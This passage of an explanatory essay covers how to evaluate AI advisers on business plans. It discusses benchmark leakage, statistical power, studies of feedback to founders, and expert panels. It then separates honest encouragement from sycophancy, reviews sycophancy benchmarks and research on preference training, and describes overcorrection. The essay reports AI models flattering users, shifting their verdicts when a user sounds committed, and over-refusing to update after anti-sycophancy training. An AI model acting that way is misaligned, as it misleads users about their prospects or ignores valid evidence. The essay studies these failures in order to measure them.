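| Names of founders and institutions removed | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| Final version | 15.1% | 1.3% |

The final version also omits locations and dates. It gives the length of each job only as a range of years and sorts the founders' industries into 61 groups of at least 10 founders each. Chen and colleagues dropped founders whom a model had identified at least twice, and they keep the test set private so future models can't train on it.

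The remaining 1.3% may still matter, because at that rate a model would recognize about 11 of the benchmark's 810 successful founders, and DeepSeek-V3, the model with the highest precision, correctly endorsed only about 24. In small trials, unsuccessful founders were about a third as likely to be identified as successful ones, so a model could do well by endorsing people who seem familiar. Chen and colleagues checked for this by reading the models' reasoning in the part of the data where precision was unusually high. They found no explicit identifications, but a model could be influenced by a career it partly recognizes without naming the founder.

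Anonymization also removes facts that an adviser needs. A new restaurant's prospects depend heavily on the city and the year, but both are clues to its identity. Removing the founders whom models recognize probably also removes some of the best-known successes. Chen and colleagues found that adding exact university rankings made founders harder to identify, partly because the models interpreted them using current rankings instead of the ones in the data. The same mistake could lead a model to misjudge a founder's education.

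Prospective testing, as in the Kickstarter tournament, avoids the problem because the adviser commits to a verdict before anyone knows the outcome. But Chen and colleagues say that startups typically need 8 to 12 years for a success of the size they count, so a model tested on that outcome would be long obsolete when its results came in. Evaluators can choose faster outcomes, such as money raised within weeks, but these may not be what the founder cares about.

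A compromise is to use plans whose outcomes became known only after the model's training ended. The evaluator then has to block web search and repeat the work for each new model. At any given time, there will also be few such plans with outcomes that took years to settle.

### How little sixty successes can show

The Waterloo analysts' sensitivity of 75% is based on only 60 successes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 84%. The false-encouragement rate is more precise, at 17% to 24%, because there were 499 failures. The likelihood ratio of 3.6 could plausibly be between 2.9 and 4.6.

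Sensitivity in the second survey was 35%, with an interval of about 22% to 50%, so the fall from 75% is too large to be plausibly due to chance. But 60 successes are too few to choose between two fairly similar advisers. If a second adviser had endorsed 39 of them, compared with the first adviser's 45, the two might have disagreed on only 10, with the first endorsing eight of those and the second endorsing two. Equally good advisers would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

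Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many successes, or 240. That means about 2,240 ideas at the Waterloo base rate, and about 12,600 at the 1.9% rate for very large startup successes. A model could read that many plans quickly, but someone would have to find out what happened to each one.

Adding successes to the test set saves effort, but they should come from the same population as the failures. If an evaluator took successes from magazine profiles and failures from a government register, a model could learn to tell the two kinds of source apart. A larger sample would narrow the interval around the estimate, but it wouldn't correct the error caused by untried plans or self-fulfilling advice.

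### What happens to people who get advice

An accurate adviser is useful only if people act on the advice and are better off for it. Studying this requires comparing them with similar people who received different advice or none.

Such a comparison is possible because founders in 34 of the competitions in Howell's study were privately given their rank. Low-ranked losers would be more likely to quit than high-ranked ones even without this feedback, because their ventures were worse on average. Howell therefore measured the gap between the two groups in competitions with and without feedback. Losers in the bottom half were 6 percentage points less likely to continue than those in the top half without feedback, and almost 15 points less likely with it. The difference of 8.6 points amounts to a 13% increase in abandonment, most of which appeared within six months.

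Founders responded much more when more judges had scored them, and less when they had already raised outside money. The effect was larger for women (18 points) than for men (7 points), but the difference was not statistically significant. Feedback also seems to have encouraged the losers who nearly won to continue, at least as much as it led the weakest to quit.

Howell did not assign feedback at random, so the two kinds of competition might have attracted different founders. Several checks make this less likely. For example, none of the competitions advertised the feedback, and one program that gave it only in 2011 showed an effect of 11 to 13 points. The measure of survival is also crude. Howell counted a venture as continuing only if it had at least one employee besides the founder in August 2016, so a founder still working alone counted as having quit.

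It is harder to say whether the founders who quit were better off. Among the lower-ranked half of losing ventures, other companies eventually bought 2.1% of those in competitions with feedback and 3.2% of those in competitions without it. Howell found no stock market listings in either group and thinks the acquisitions were minor, so feedback seems to have prevented few successes. If feedback caused the whole difference, about one in eight of the founders who quit because of it would have given up a company that someone would have bought. That is four times the acquisition rate for low-ranked ventures without feedback, so chance or the kind of founder each competition attracted probably explains part of the difference. Founders who quit after feedback were no less likely to hold leadership jobs later, but Howell had no data on their earnings.

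The Waterloo inventors who persisted show why advice to stop often fails. *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* found that optimists spent 166% more than pessimists after being told to stop, and that inventors who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. Overconfidence in their own judgment made no difference. Adomdza's *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?* also found effects of optimism and an illusion of control over the outcome. Without a comparison group, these findings can't show how many inventors stopped because of the advice. Some of the 71% who spent no more money would have stopped anyway.

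In *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt randomized advice. He invited people who were undecided about a choice, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, to toss a virtual coin on a website, and they tossed it more than 20,000 times. People whose toss came up "change" were more likely to make the change, and on important decisions they reported being happier six months later than people whose toss came up "no change".

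Because the coin toss was unrelated to the merits of anyone's plan, Levitt in effect randomly assigned each person an always-encouraging or always-skeptical adviser, and people assigned the encouraging one did better. This is good evidence that some people who are torn over a big change are too cautious. But the participants were volunteers willing to let a coin influence them, they rated their own happiness, and many of their decisions had nothing to do with business. The result doesn't apply to someone who is already sure, or whose plan has an obvious flaw.

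In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs either a GPT-4 business mentor on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. On average, the mentor made no difference to revenue and profit. Businesses that were doing well at the start improved by about 15%, while those that were doing badly got about 8% worse. The weaker group asked for help with harder problems.

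That trial tested advice on running an existing business, not on whether to start one, and it used GPT-4, which is now an old model. Its most useful finding for evaluators is that the same adviser can help one group and harm another. An average over all users would have hidden both effects.

### Panels of experts

Experiments are slow, and nobody can run one for every plan, so evaluators can also ask a panel of experts what the adviser should have said. Experts can judge a plan that nobody tried, and if they don't know the outcome, luck can't influence them. They can give reasons, such as a rent higher than the café's likely sales. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using experts' judgments to fill in missing outcomes where the experts consistently agree, provided there is reason to think the consistency comes from expertise.

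Experts often disagree about business ideas. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) had 27 experts score about 300 product ideas that language models had generated from patents. The experts had at least five years' experience in the field and used a detailed scoring guide. An agreement score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is what chance would produce. For ideas based on language-technology patents, agreement was 0.48 on market size and 0.33 on innovativeness, but −0.03 on technical validity and −0.23 on whether customers needed the product.

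Hirota and colleagues report more agreement on which ideas were above average. For each pair of experts, they divided the number of ideas that both placed in their top half by the number that at least one did. But two experts who each picked half of the ideas at random would score about 0.33 on this measure rather than 0, and some of the published values are between 0.33 and 0.43.

The experts were at least fairly consistent with themselves. A language model shown one expert's past scores predicted that expert's new scores better than a model shown other experts' scores. An average across the panel may therefore describe a standard that no expert on it holds. For some purposes it would be better to keep the scores separate and report how many experts would endorse the plan.

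Averaging scores helps when judges differ only in how lenient or harsh they are. In Howell's competitions, lenient judges gave higher scores, but with about 17 judges per venture, their leniency did not shift overall ranks enough to change who quit. A large panel can also make judges seem to agree more than they do. Åstebro and Koehler cite a 1986 test in which 86 judges rated six products on cues like those used in Waterloo, with a reliability of 0.84 to 0.96. If those figures describe the average of all 86 judges, the correlation between any two of them could be as low as 0.06.

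Averaging experts' opinions can't remove a mistake they share. Jang and Kaplan studied the scores a venture capital firm gave the startups it considered. Its scores for the founding team best predicted whether a startup would raise at least $1 million, but they didn't explain larger rounds or eventual success. Scores for the market and the product explained those better. Other investors presumably liked the same teams, so asking more of them would have made the firm more confident without making it more accurate.

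Lyonnet and Stern found a shared bias of this kind in France. Founders who were men, had attended elite schools or were based in Paris succeeded more often, but investors gave these traits more weight than the results justified. If a panel of such investors agreed that a woman from Lyon with an ordinary degree should keep her job, their agreement would partly reflect that bias.

Evaluators can check a panel of experts for shared errors by including some plans with known outcomes, without telling the experts which ones. If the experts can't rank those plans better than chance, their verdicts on the untried plans deserve little weight, even if they are unanimous.

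## Telling warranted encouragement from sycophantic endorsement

A chatbot that endorses a third of the plans it reads may be good at recognizing promising ones, or easily satisfied, or inclined to say yes whenever the user seems to hope for it. The endorsement rate can't show which, because it combines three properties that vary separately:

- discrimination: how well the adviser rates plans that will succeed above plans that will fail
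- the line for endorsement: how promising a plan has to look before the adviser says yes
- the framing shift: how much the verdict changes when the user's wishes or ownership change and the evidence about the plan does not

An endorsement is sycophantic if it comes from the framing shift. An adviser who is equally lenient with everyone may give poor advice, but not because of the user's hopes.

Psychologists separate discrimination from the line for endorsement with signal-detection theory. The theory assumes that an adviser receives a noisy signal of each plan's quality and endorses every plan whose signal is above a threshold, called the criterion. If z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

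- Discrimination = z(sensitivity) − z(false-encouragement rate)
- Criterion = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false-encouragement rate)]

A positive criterion means the adviser is reluctant to say yes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use these formulas in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* to study when language models decide to act. On a benchmark for calling software tools, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64). But gemma-2-9b rarely called a tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called one on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

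The theory also assumes that pressure to answer one way shifts the criterion without changing discrimination. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on language models and found it approximately true.

### A thousand plans and a committed user

Suppose an adviser judges 1,000 plans, of which 100 will succeed. It receives a signal for each plan, with a mean of 0 for failures, a mean of 1.5 for successes, and a standard deviation of 1 in each group. When the user sounds neutral, the adviser endorses plans with a signal above 1.5. When the user sounds committed, it lowers that threshold to 0.5, although the plans and signals are the same.

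| | User sounds neutral | User sounds committed |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed plans that succeed | 50 | 84 |
| Endorsed plans that fail | 60 | 278 |
| Precision | 45% | 23% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 71% |
| Sensitivity minus false-encouragement rate | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Heidke skill score | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood ratio | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| Net benefit per 100 plans, 10% break-even | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Net benefit per 100 plans, 30% break-even | 2.4 | −3.5 |

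An evaluator using sensitivity minus the false-encouragement rate would conclude that the adviser had improved. That score is highest when the threshold for endorsement equals the base rate, here a 10% chance of success. With neutral users, the adviser required a signal of 1.5, which corresponds to about a 25% chance, so by this standard it was too strict. At the lower line, the weakest endorsed plan has a 7% chance, which is slightly too lenient but closer to 10%.

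The fall in the Heidke score doesn't show that the adviser is sycophantic, because the score would fall by the same amount if the adviser had become more lenient with everybody. Sycophancy barely changes the ROC area. It is 0.86 both for users who sound committed and for the rest, because the adviser ranks plans equally well in each group. If the groups are the same size and the evaluator pools them, the area drops only to 0.83.

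The lower line adds 34 successes and about 218 failures, so it helps people whose break-even probability is below 13.6% and harms those above it. For people who need a 30% chance of success, the adviser's net benefit becomes negative. A committed user who needs only a 10% chance would be better off with the flattery, but only because the adviser had been too strict for that person. The adviser could have given every such user the same benefit by asking what they stood to gain and lose.

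### What makes an endorsement sycophantic

Many researchers define sycophancy by the mistake rather than its cause. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) count agreement with a user's false belief as sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* counts agreement when the context calls for correction or resistance, and *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) focuses on pleasing the user at the expense of "epistemic integrity".

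Those definitions suit questions with known answers. But when an adviser responds to a plan, nobody knows how it will turn out, and most good long shots fail. If sycophancy required a mistake, the same reply could become sycophantic two years later because a supplier went bankrupt.

The 34 extra successes in the example are a hard case for the causal definition. The adviser endorsed those plans only because their founders sounded committed, and the plans succeeded. The same habit led the adviser to endorse 218 plans that failed, and the 34 founders had no way to know which group they were in, though someone who judges by results would call the advice they got good. A committed user who hears "yes" has a 23% chance of success, compared with 45% for a neutral user who hears it. Even when it turns out to be right, an endorsement is weaker evidence of success for a committed user because the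 adviser gives it more easily.

The causal definition also lets us identify sycophancy without guessing at motives. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that the word "sycophancy" traditionally implies calculated insincerity for personal gain, which assumes a human agent. A framing shift requires only that the verdict would have changed if the user had wanted something else.

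A single reply can't show whether a model holds an opinion or is echoing the user's, so telling them apart requires testing both sides of a question. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found that the model Llama-3-8B agreed 90% of the time with users who thought books were better than movies. It disagreed about as often with users who preferred movies, which suggests a consistent opinion. On cats and dogs, it agreed with users whichever animal they preferred.

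An adviser can be kind without endorsing the plan. He can tell the cook that her menu sounds wonderful and her nerves are understandable, and still advise her to keep her job. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) argue in *SyPS* that a model should adapt its tone to the user but keep its judgment the same. Some measures of sycophancy don't separate the two. The *ELEPHANT* benchmark, which defines sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's self-image, counts emotional validation, so the reply to the cook could raise a model's sycophancy score even if its verdict never changed.

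Kind wording can still obscure the adviser's judgment. If the reply is so gentle that the cook misses the warning and resigns the next morning, the frank advice has failed. An evaluator could check for this by asking readers what they think the adviser recommended, but Batzner and colleagues found that none of the studies they reviewed had measured how people perceive sycophantic replies.

Enthusiasm is harder to judge because it can be evidence. A founder who has worked on a prototype every evening for two years may well be more likely to finish it than one who thought of the idea that day. *BASIL* (2025) warns that a prompt meant to induce sycophancy may contain valid evidence, so a changed answer can be a rational update.

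In the example, lowering the line from 1.5 to 0.5 without lowering the required chance of success would make sense only if commitment multiplied the odds of success by about 4.5, so that committed founders succeeded about a third of the time in a population where the average is a tenth. The Waterloo analysts' endorsement, after five to seven hours of work, multiplied the odds by 3.6. An excited tone is unlikely to be more informative than that, especially since the Waterloo optimists also spent more on ideas the analysts had told them to drop.

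A user's wishes can also affect whether a venture is worth trying. Someone who would enjoy running a bookshop even at a small loss can accept a lower chance of profit than someone who wouldn't. An adviser who takes this into account is responding to what the person would gain, not to what they would like to hear. Asking for a probability as well as a verdict helps distinguish the two, because loving books can justify opening a shop with a 20% chance of profit but is no reason to raise the estimate to 40%.

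### How the always-skeptical adviser would score on current measures

The Stanford study *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* measured how often replies explicitly affirmed the user's action, excluding replies that took no position. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the action 39% of the time, well below the models' average. On 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

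*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) objects to human baselines because models and people disagree about moral questions for many reasons, so a gap between them may not reflect sycophancy. The Reddit posts also share a weakness with the trials of silly business ideas, since an adviser who condemned every poster would score perfectly. *ELEPHANT* partly addresses this by describing the same conflict from each side, and finds that models side with whoever is asking. But an adviser who blamed both people would also pass that test.

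Anthropic's study of personal guidance, published in April 2026, classified 9% of Claude's personal guidance conversations as sycophantic. The share was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. It was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when the user didn't. The automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly. An adviser who criticized every plan and never gave way would meet nearly all of these criteria. The praise criterion could in principle count against an adviser who ignored good ideas, but the study reports only excessive validation.

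*Sycophantic Praise* has a more exact standard. It estimates how much praise a user deserves from the quality of the contribution and the ability one would expect of that person, so an engineer earns less praise for simple arithmetic than a five-year-old does. The excess is

- Excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

By this measure, 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash were sycophantic. The rate depended heavily on the subject. Claude's was 0.3% in chemistry and 41.9% in moral reasoning, where the quality of an answer is more open to interpretation. Business advice is probably more like moral reasoning than chemistry. The formula sets any shortfall to zero, so an adviser who never praised anybody would get a perfect score.

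The main measure in *From Preference Data to Personalization* has the same gap. Its grader first checks whether the user's claim is valid, so a model is not flagged as sycophantic for agreeing with something true. However, a model that harshly challenges a valid claim is not flagged either; the study counts that as a separate fault, "inappropriate pushback". Adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models, so a chatbot that remembers its users may flatter them more.

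Other tests measure the framing shift directly. One of Syco-bench's four tests compares a model's assessment of an idea when it is presented as the user's and when it is presented as someone else's. Models' scores on the four tests are only weakly related, so a model that treats users' ideas fairly may still side with a user in a dispute with a friend. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (Ben Natan and Tsur, 2026) presents a disagreement as a bet, so that favouring the user means another person loses.

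*SyPS* tests a model on eight versions of the same situation, one neutral and the others with added cues such as confidence, distress or a request for reassurance. Its sensitivity score is the share of version pairs in which the model's verdicts differ. If a model sides with the user in three of the eight versions, 15 of the 28 pairs differ, for a score of 0.54. Requests for reassurance and emotional pressure often made the nine tested models more agreeable, and some models that were only moderately agreeable in the neutral version shifted a lot.

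That score doesn't record the direction of the change, so an indecisive adviser can appear sycophantic. An adviser who tossed a coin for every version would average 0.5 while ignoring the user entirely. Averaging several replies to each version and recording which way the verdict moved would fix this.

The table compares how the two fixed advisers would do.

| Measure | What counts against the model | Always-skeptical | Always-encouraging |
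|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford study, Reddit posts | Siding with a poster judged to be wrong | Perfect | Worst possible |
| Anthropic's classifier | Giving way, undue praise, lack of frankness | Near perfect | Poor |
| *Sycophantic Praise* | Praise beyond what is warranted | Perfect | Poor |
| *From Preference Data to Personalization* | Failing to challenge a claim that needs it | Perfect | Poor |
| Syco-bench, attribution test | Preferring an idea because it is the user's | Perfect | Perfect |
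| *SyPS*, sensitivity score | Verdicts that differ between framings | Perfect | Perfect |

Both fixed advisers' perfect scores on the last two measures are accurate, since the user influences neither adviser. Those scores show that a framing test has to be combined with a test of discrimination. The first four measures are more likely to mislead a developer, because a model can improve on them by becoming more negative about everything.

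### How rewards for approval encourage endorsement

The Stanford researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, who read or received advice about personal conflicts. People who got sycophantic replies rated them about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. A company that trains its model on such ratings, as OpenAI did when it added users' thumbs-up clicks to GPT-4o's training, would reward the replies that left people worse informed.

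Shapira and colleagues work out how training turns a small preference into a larger change in behaviour. Developers often train a reward model to predict which reply people will prefer, then adjust the language model to earn more reward without moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case,

- New probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the training. Suppose 30% of a model's possible replies to a plan endorse it, and endorsing replies earn one more point of reward than the rest. At β = 1 the share of endorsements rises to 54%, and at β = 2 to 76%. A model that was almost certain of its verdict to begin with would change much less.

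The effect of training depends on when people give a reply the extra point. If they favor endorsements equally whoever is asking, the model learns a lower threshold for endorsing any plan. If they give the point only when the reply agrees with what the user has said, the model learns to change its assessment based on how the user frames the plan. Shapira and colleagues propose removing the bonus for agreement, which targets the second problem and might leave the first.

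Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. They compared the copies on three sycophancy benchmarks, making nine comparisons. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

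A larger change came earlier, when the developers trained the models on example replies and scores on *ELEPHANT* rose from 41–53% to 75–84%. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of examples may matter more than users' preferences.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* also finds that people's preference for agreement is weak on average and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. But the preference varies by dataset. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, raters preferred the more agreeable reply by a margin of 23 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions. The margin was 3 points in a dataset rated by paid workers, and slightly negative in one designed to study diverse values.

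These findings are compatible with the GPT-4o episode. Preference training doesn't necessarily make a model more sycophantic, and a model can become sycophantic without it. The risk seems greatest when the people asking for advice also rate the answers, as when users click to rate a chatbot's replies.

### Overcorrection

Training against sycophancy can overcorrect, although researchers have mostly looked for this in factual questions. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) let a model answer, then either expressed doubt without a reason or supplied a note with real evidence. Training a version of Llama 3.1 to withstand pressure on fact-checking questions made it 33 percentage points less likely to abandon a correct answer, but also about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when it saw the evidence. A similar trade-off appeared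 on three of the four datasets for three of the four models. The fourth model already resisted pressure well, and the training made it worse.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a similar result. The researchers took 1,000 questions that models had got wrong and had a user suggest the correct answer while saying they were unsure. Models trained on anti-sycophancy examples accepted the correction only 27% to 47% of the time, compared with 65% to 80% for models trained with the researchers' own method, which rewards better reasoning.

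Buchan tried to reduce agreement by altering Llama-3-8B's internal activity while it generated text. Agreement fell by 89% on the topics where the model had echoed the user, but agreement with true statements, such as "the Earth is round", also fell by a fifth. A test that used only false statements would not have shown this second drop, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

The closest evidence on ideas comes from *A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026), which compared several anti-sycophancy methods on the small model Gemma-2-2B. On Syco-bench's attribution test, a positive score means that the model favours the user's idea, and a negative score means that it favours the other person's. Training on synthetic examples moved the score from 0.53 to −0.74, so the model went from favouring the user to favouring the other person. Choosing the method with the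 lowest score would therefore have selected a model biased against users' ideas.

Some untrained models already have a mild bias against users. Ma and colleagues found that the same reference note corrected fewer wrong answers when the user presented it as their own belief. The share corrected fell from 61% to 54% for Llama 3.1 and from 54% to 40% for Qwen3-8B. A model might likewise give less weight to a founder's real sales figures because they come from the user, although trusting a user's claim less than a reference note can be reasonable when nobody can verify the claim.

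The trade-off between keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones isn't inevitable. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked models "Are you sure?" after right and wrong answers. When Qwen3-4B had to answer at once, suppressing its tendency to change its mind eliminated the 6% of cases in which it abandoned a right answer, but cut its corrections of wrong ones from 14% to under 2%. In a separate test without suppression, Lee let the model reply in up to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 96. It then corrected 43% of its wrong answers instead of 12%, while the share of right answers it abandoned rose only from 8% to 14%.

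Lee concludes that sycophancy tests should allow full replies and report corrections as well as cases where the model gives in. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* similarly tests whether a model can accept correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones. An adviser that never changes its mind would fail to accept the correct suggestions.

None of these experiments had a model judge a plan, and most used small models. They show that making a model less agreeable often makes it less responsive to good reasons, which is only indirect evidence that it would criticize good plans needlessly. Evidence about a widely used chatbot is harder to interpret. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on invented conversations about relationships, and it was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. But the test only replayed real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic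 and should have resisted more, so it can't show whether Opus 4.7 also resists when it should agree.

The problem could be worse for plans than for facts because most plans fail. In the example with 1,000 plans, raising the endorsement threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 increases accuracy from 71% to 89%, and raising it until the adviser endorses nothing brings accuracy to 90%. A developer who trained a model on recorded outcomes and scored it by accuracy could turn it into the always-skeptical adviser while its score kept improving.

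### A test that combines outcomes, framings, probabilities and stakes

*PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) provides part of a better design. The researchers asked 22 models each question twice, once neutrally and once with a confident expert endorsing a wrong answer, and recorded both the replies and the probabilities behind them. GPT-4 adopted the wrong answer 80% of the time and GPT-5 only 4%. GPT-4's probability for the wrong answer also rose by 0.69 on average, so the pressure changed more than the wording of its replies. But the expert was always wrong, so a model that ignored every user would have resisted the pressure perfectly.

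For advice on plans, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Collect plans from one population with recorded outcomes, such as the Waterloo inventions, and remove details that would let a model recognize them. Keep the real base rate, or correct for any added successes.
2. Write each plan in several versions with identical facts. In one the author is a stranger, in another the user hopes to go ahead, and in a third the user would be relieved to hear "no". Include the hours and money already spent in every version, so that commitment as evidence stays constant.
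3. Ask for the probability of a defined success by a defined date, then for a verdict.
4. Repeat with different stakes, so that the same user needs a 5% chance in one version and a 30% chance in another.
5. Start a new conversation each time, ask several times and average the answers.

The third version of each plan can expose a model that has learned to resist enthusiasm in particular. Such a model would endorse a plan more readily for a reluctant user than for a hopeful one.

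A good adviser's answers should change in some of these comparisons and stay the same in others.

| What differs between versions | Stated probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The user's hopes, or whose plan it is | Should stay the same | Should stay the same |
| What the user could gain or lose | Should stay the same | Should change if the break-even probability crosses the stated one |
| The evidence about the plan | Should change | Should change if the new probability crosses the break-even one |

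Asking an adviser for both a probability of success and a recommendation distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. The adviser may falsely tell a hopeful user that a plan with a 7% chance of success has a 25% chance. Or the adviser may give the correct 7% but still urge the user to go ahead, even though the user needs at least a 25% chance for the plan to be worthwhile. In the second case, the user could notice that the advice contradicts the estimate.

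The next table shows the expected results for five advisers on the example's 1,000 plans. The discriminating adviser reads each signal correctly and endorses a plan when its chance of success exceeds the user's break-even probability. The sycophantic adviser reads signals equally well but ignores the stakes. When the user sounds committed, it also multiplies the odds of success by 4.5, which lowers its line from 1.5 to 0.5. The uninformed but calibrated adviser gives every plan a 10% chance. The two fixed advisers give every plan 0% and 100%, respectively.

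| Adviser | ROC area | Framing shift in share endorsed | Share endorsed, neutral user (needs 5% / 30%) | Brier skill (neutral / committed user) | Net benefit per 100 plans, committed user (needs 5% / 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-skeptical | 0.50 | 0 | 0% / 0% | −0.11 / −0.11 | 0 / 0 |
| Always-encouraging | 0.50 | 0 | 100% / 100% | −9.0 / −9.0 | 5.3 / −28.6 |
| Sycophantic | 0.86 | +25 points | 11% / 11% | 0.24 / −0.14 | 7.0 / −3.5 |
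| Uninformed but calibrated | 0.50 | 0 | 100% / 0% | 0 / 0 | 5.3 / 0 |
| Discriminating | 0.86 | 0 | 45% / 9% | 0.24 / 0.24 | 7.0 / 2.5 |

Each of the last three columns distinguishes all five advisers, but only because it compares two kinds of user or two break-even probabilities. The first two columns are less informative because the ROC area, measured among users who sound alike, can't distinguish the sycophantic adviser from the discriminating one, and the framing shift can't distinguish the discriminating adviser from the three who know nothing about individual plans. Among those three, the response to stakes identifies the calibrated adviser, who encourages people with little to lose and discourages people with a lot to lose.

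The sycophantic adviser's probabilities are as good as the discriminating adviser's when users are neutral, but with committed users they score worse than giving every plan a zero chance, although the adviser still ranks the plans equally well. Its verdicts still serve committed users well if a 5% chance of success is enough to justify going ahead, so a test that used only cheap, low-risk plans could miss the harm caused by sycophancy.

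Real chatbots will probably fall between these patterns, and some results will be hard to interpret. For example, an adviser could fail to respond to stakes because it doesn't understand them. The wording of the base rate can matter too. *Represented but misread* found that models before post-training (the later stages that turn them into assistants) adjusted too little to a stated base rate, while two of the post-trained models adjusted too much, by an amount that depended on the wording. The evaluator should therefore word the base rate the same way in every version.

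The framing part of the test is much easier to run than the rest because it doesn't require outcomes. An evaluator can use plans that nobody has tried, including ones written last week that no model has seen. This part also needs few plans. If a quarter of verdicts changed from no to yes when the user sounded committed, 40 plans would produce about ten changes, all in the same direction. If the changes were random, all ten would go the same way in only about one in 500 tests. Measuring discrimination takes hundreds of plans and years of waiting, so a developer could check every new model for a framing shift and test discrimination less often.

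Users can roughly test a chatbot's encouragement for sycophancy by describing their plan as a stranger's in a new conversation, with the same facts and the chatbot's memory turned off, and asking for the chance of success. If the estimate is much lower than the one they got when they presented the plan as their own, some of the encouragement depended on the plan being theirs.
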